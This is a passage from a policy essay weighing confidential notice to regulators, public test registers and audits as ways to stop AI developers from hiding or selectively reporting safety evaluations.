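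Confidential notice to a regulator seems the gentlest option. The developer and reviewer would file the same documents, but only officials would read them. This would suit findings that really are too dangerous to publish, and legislators could still learn something from an annual count of early withdrawals. But customers would remain uninformed, as doctors were when only the FDA knew about the failed antidepressant trials.

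It is also unclear whether developers would prefer confidential notice to officials over public disclosure. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may be less willing to volunteer for evaluation if evaluators might report to government. After the administration ordered Anthropic to disable two models, a company could reasonably fear officials more than press coverage. Confidential notice is most useful alongside a public register, with a clear limit on what officials may do with the extra detail.

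Developers might also respond by testing in-house or by testing less. Companies run so many automated tests during training that registering each one would make the important entries hard to find. The rule could instead require developers to register only the in-house tests they intend to use in a public safety claim or a launch decision, and to answer Reuel and colleagues' question about unreported tests on earlier versions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. An auditor who found logs from three trials but only one registration could ask about the other two.

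A developer could still avoid the test most likely to embarrass it. Requiring outside reviews to cover a minimum list of areas would limit this. For in-house testing, the auditor would have to ask about gaps, such as why a company that studies its model's coding ability in detail has no results on hacking.
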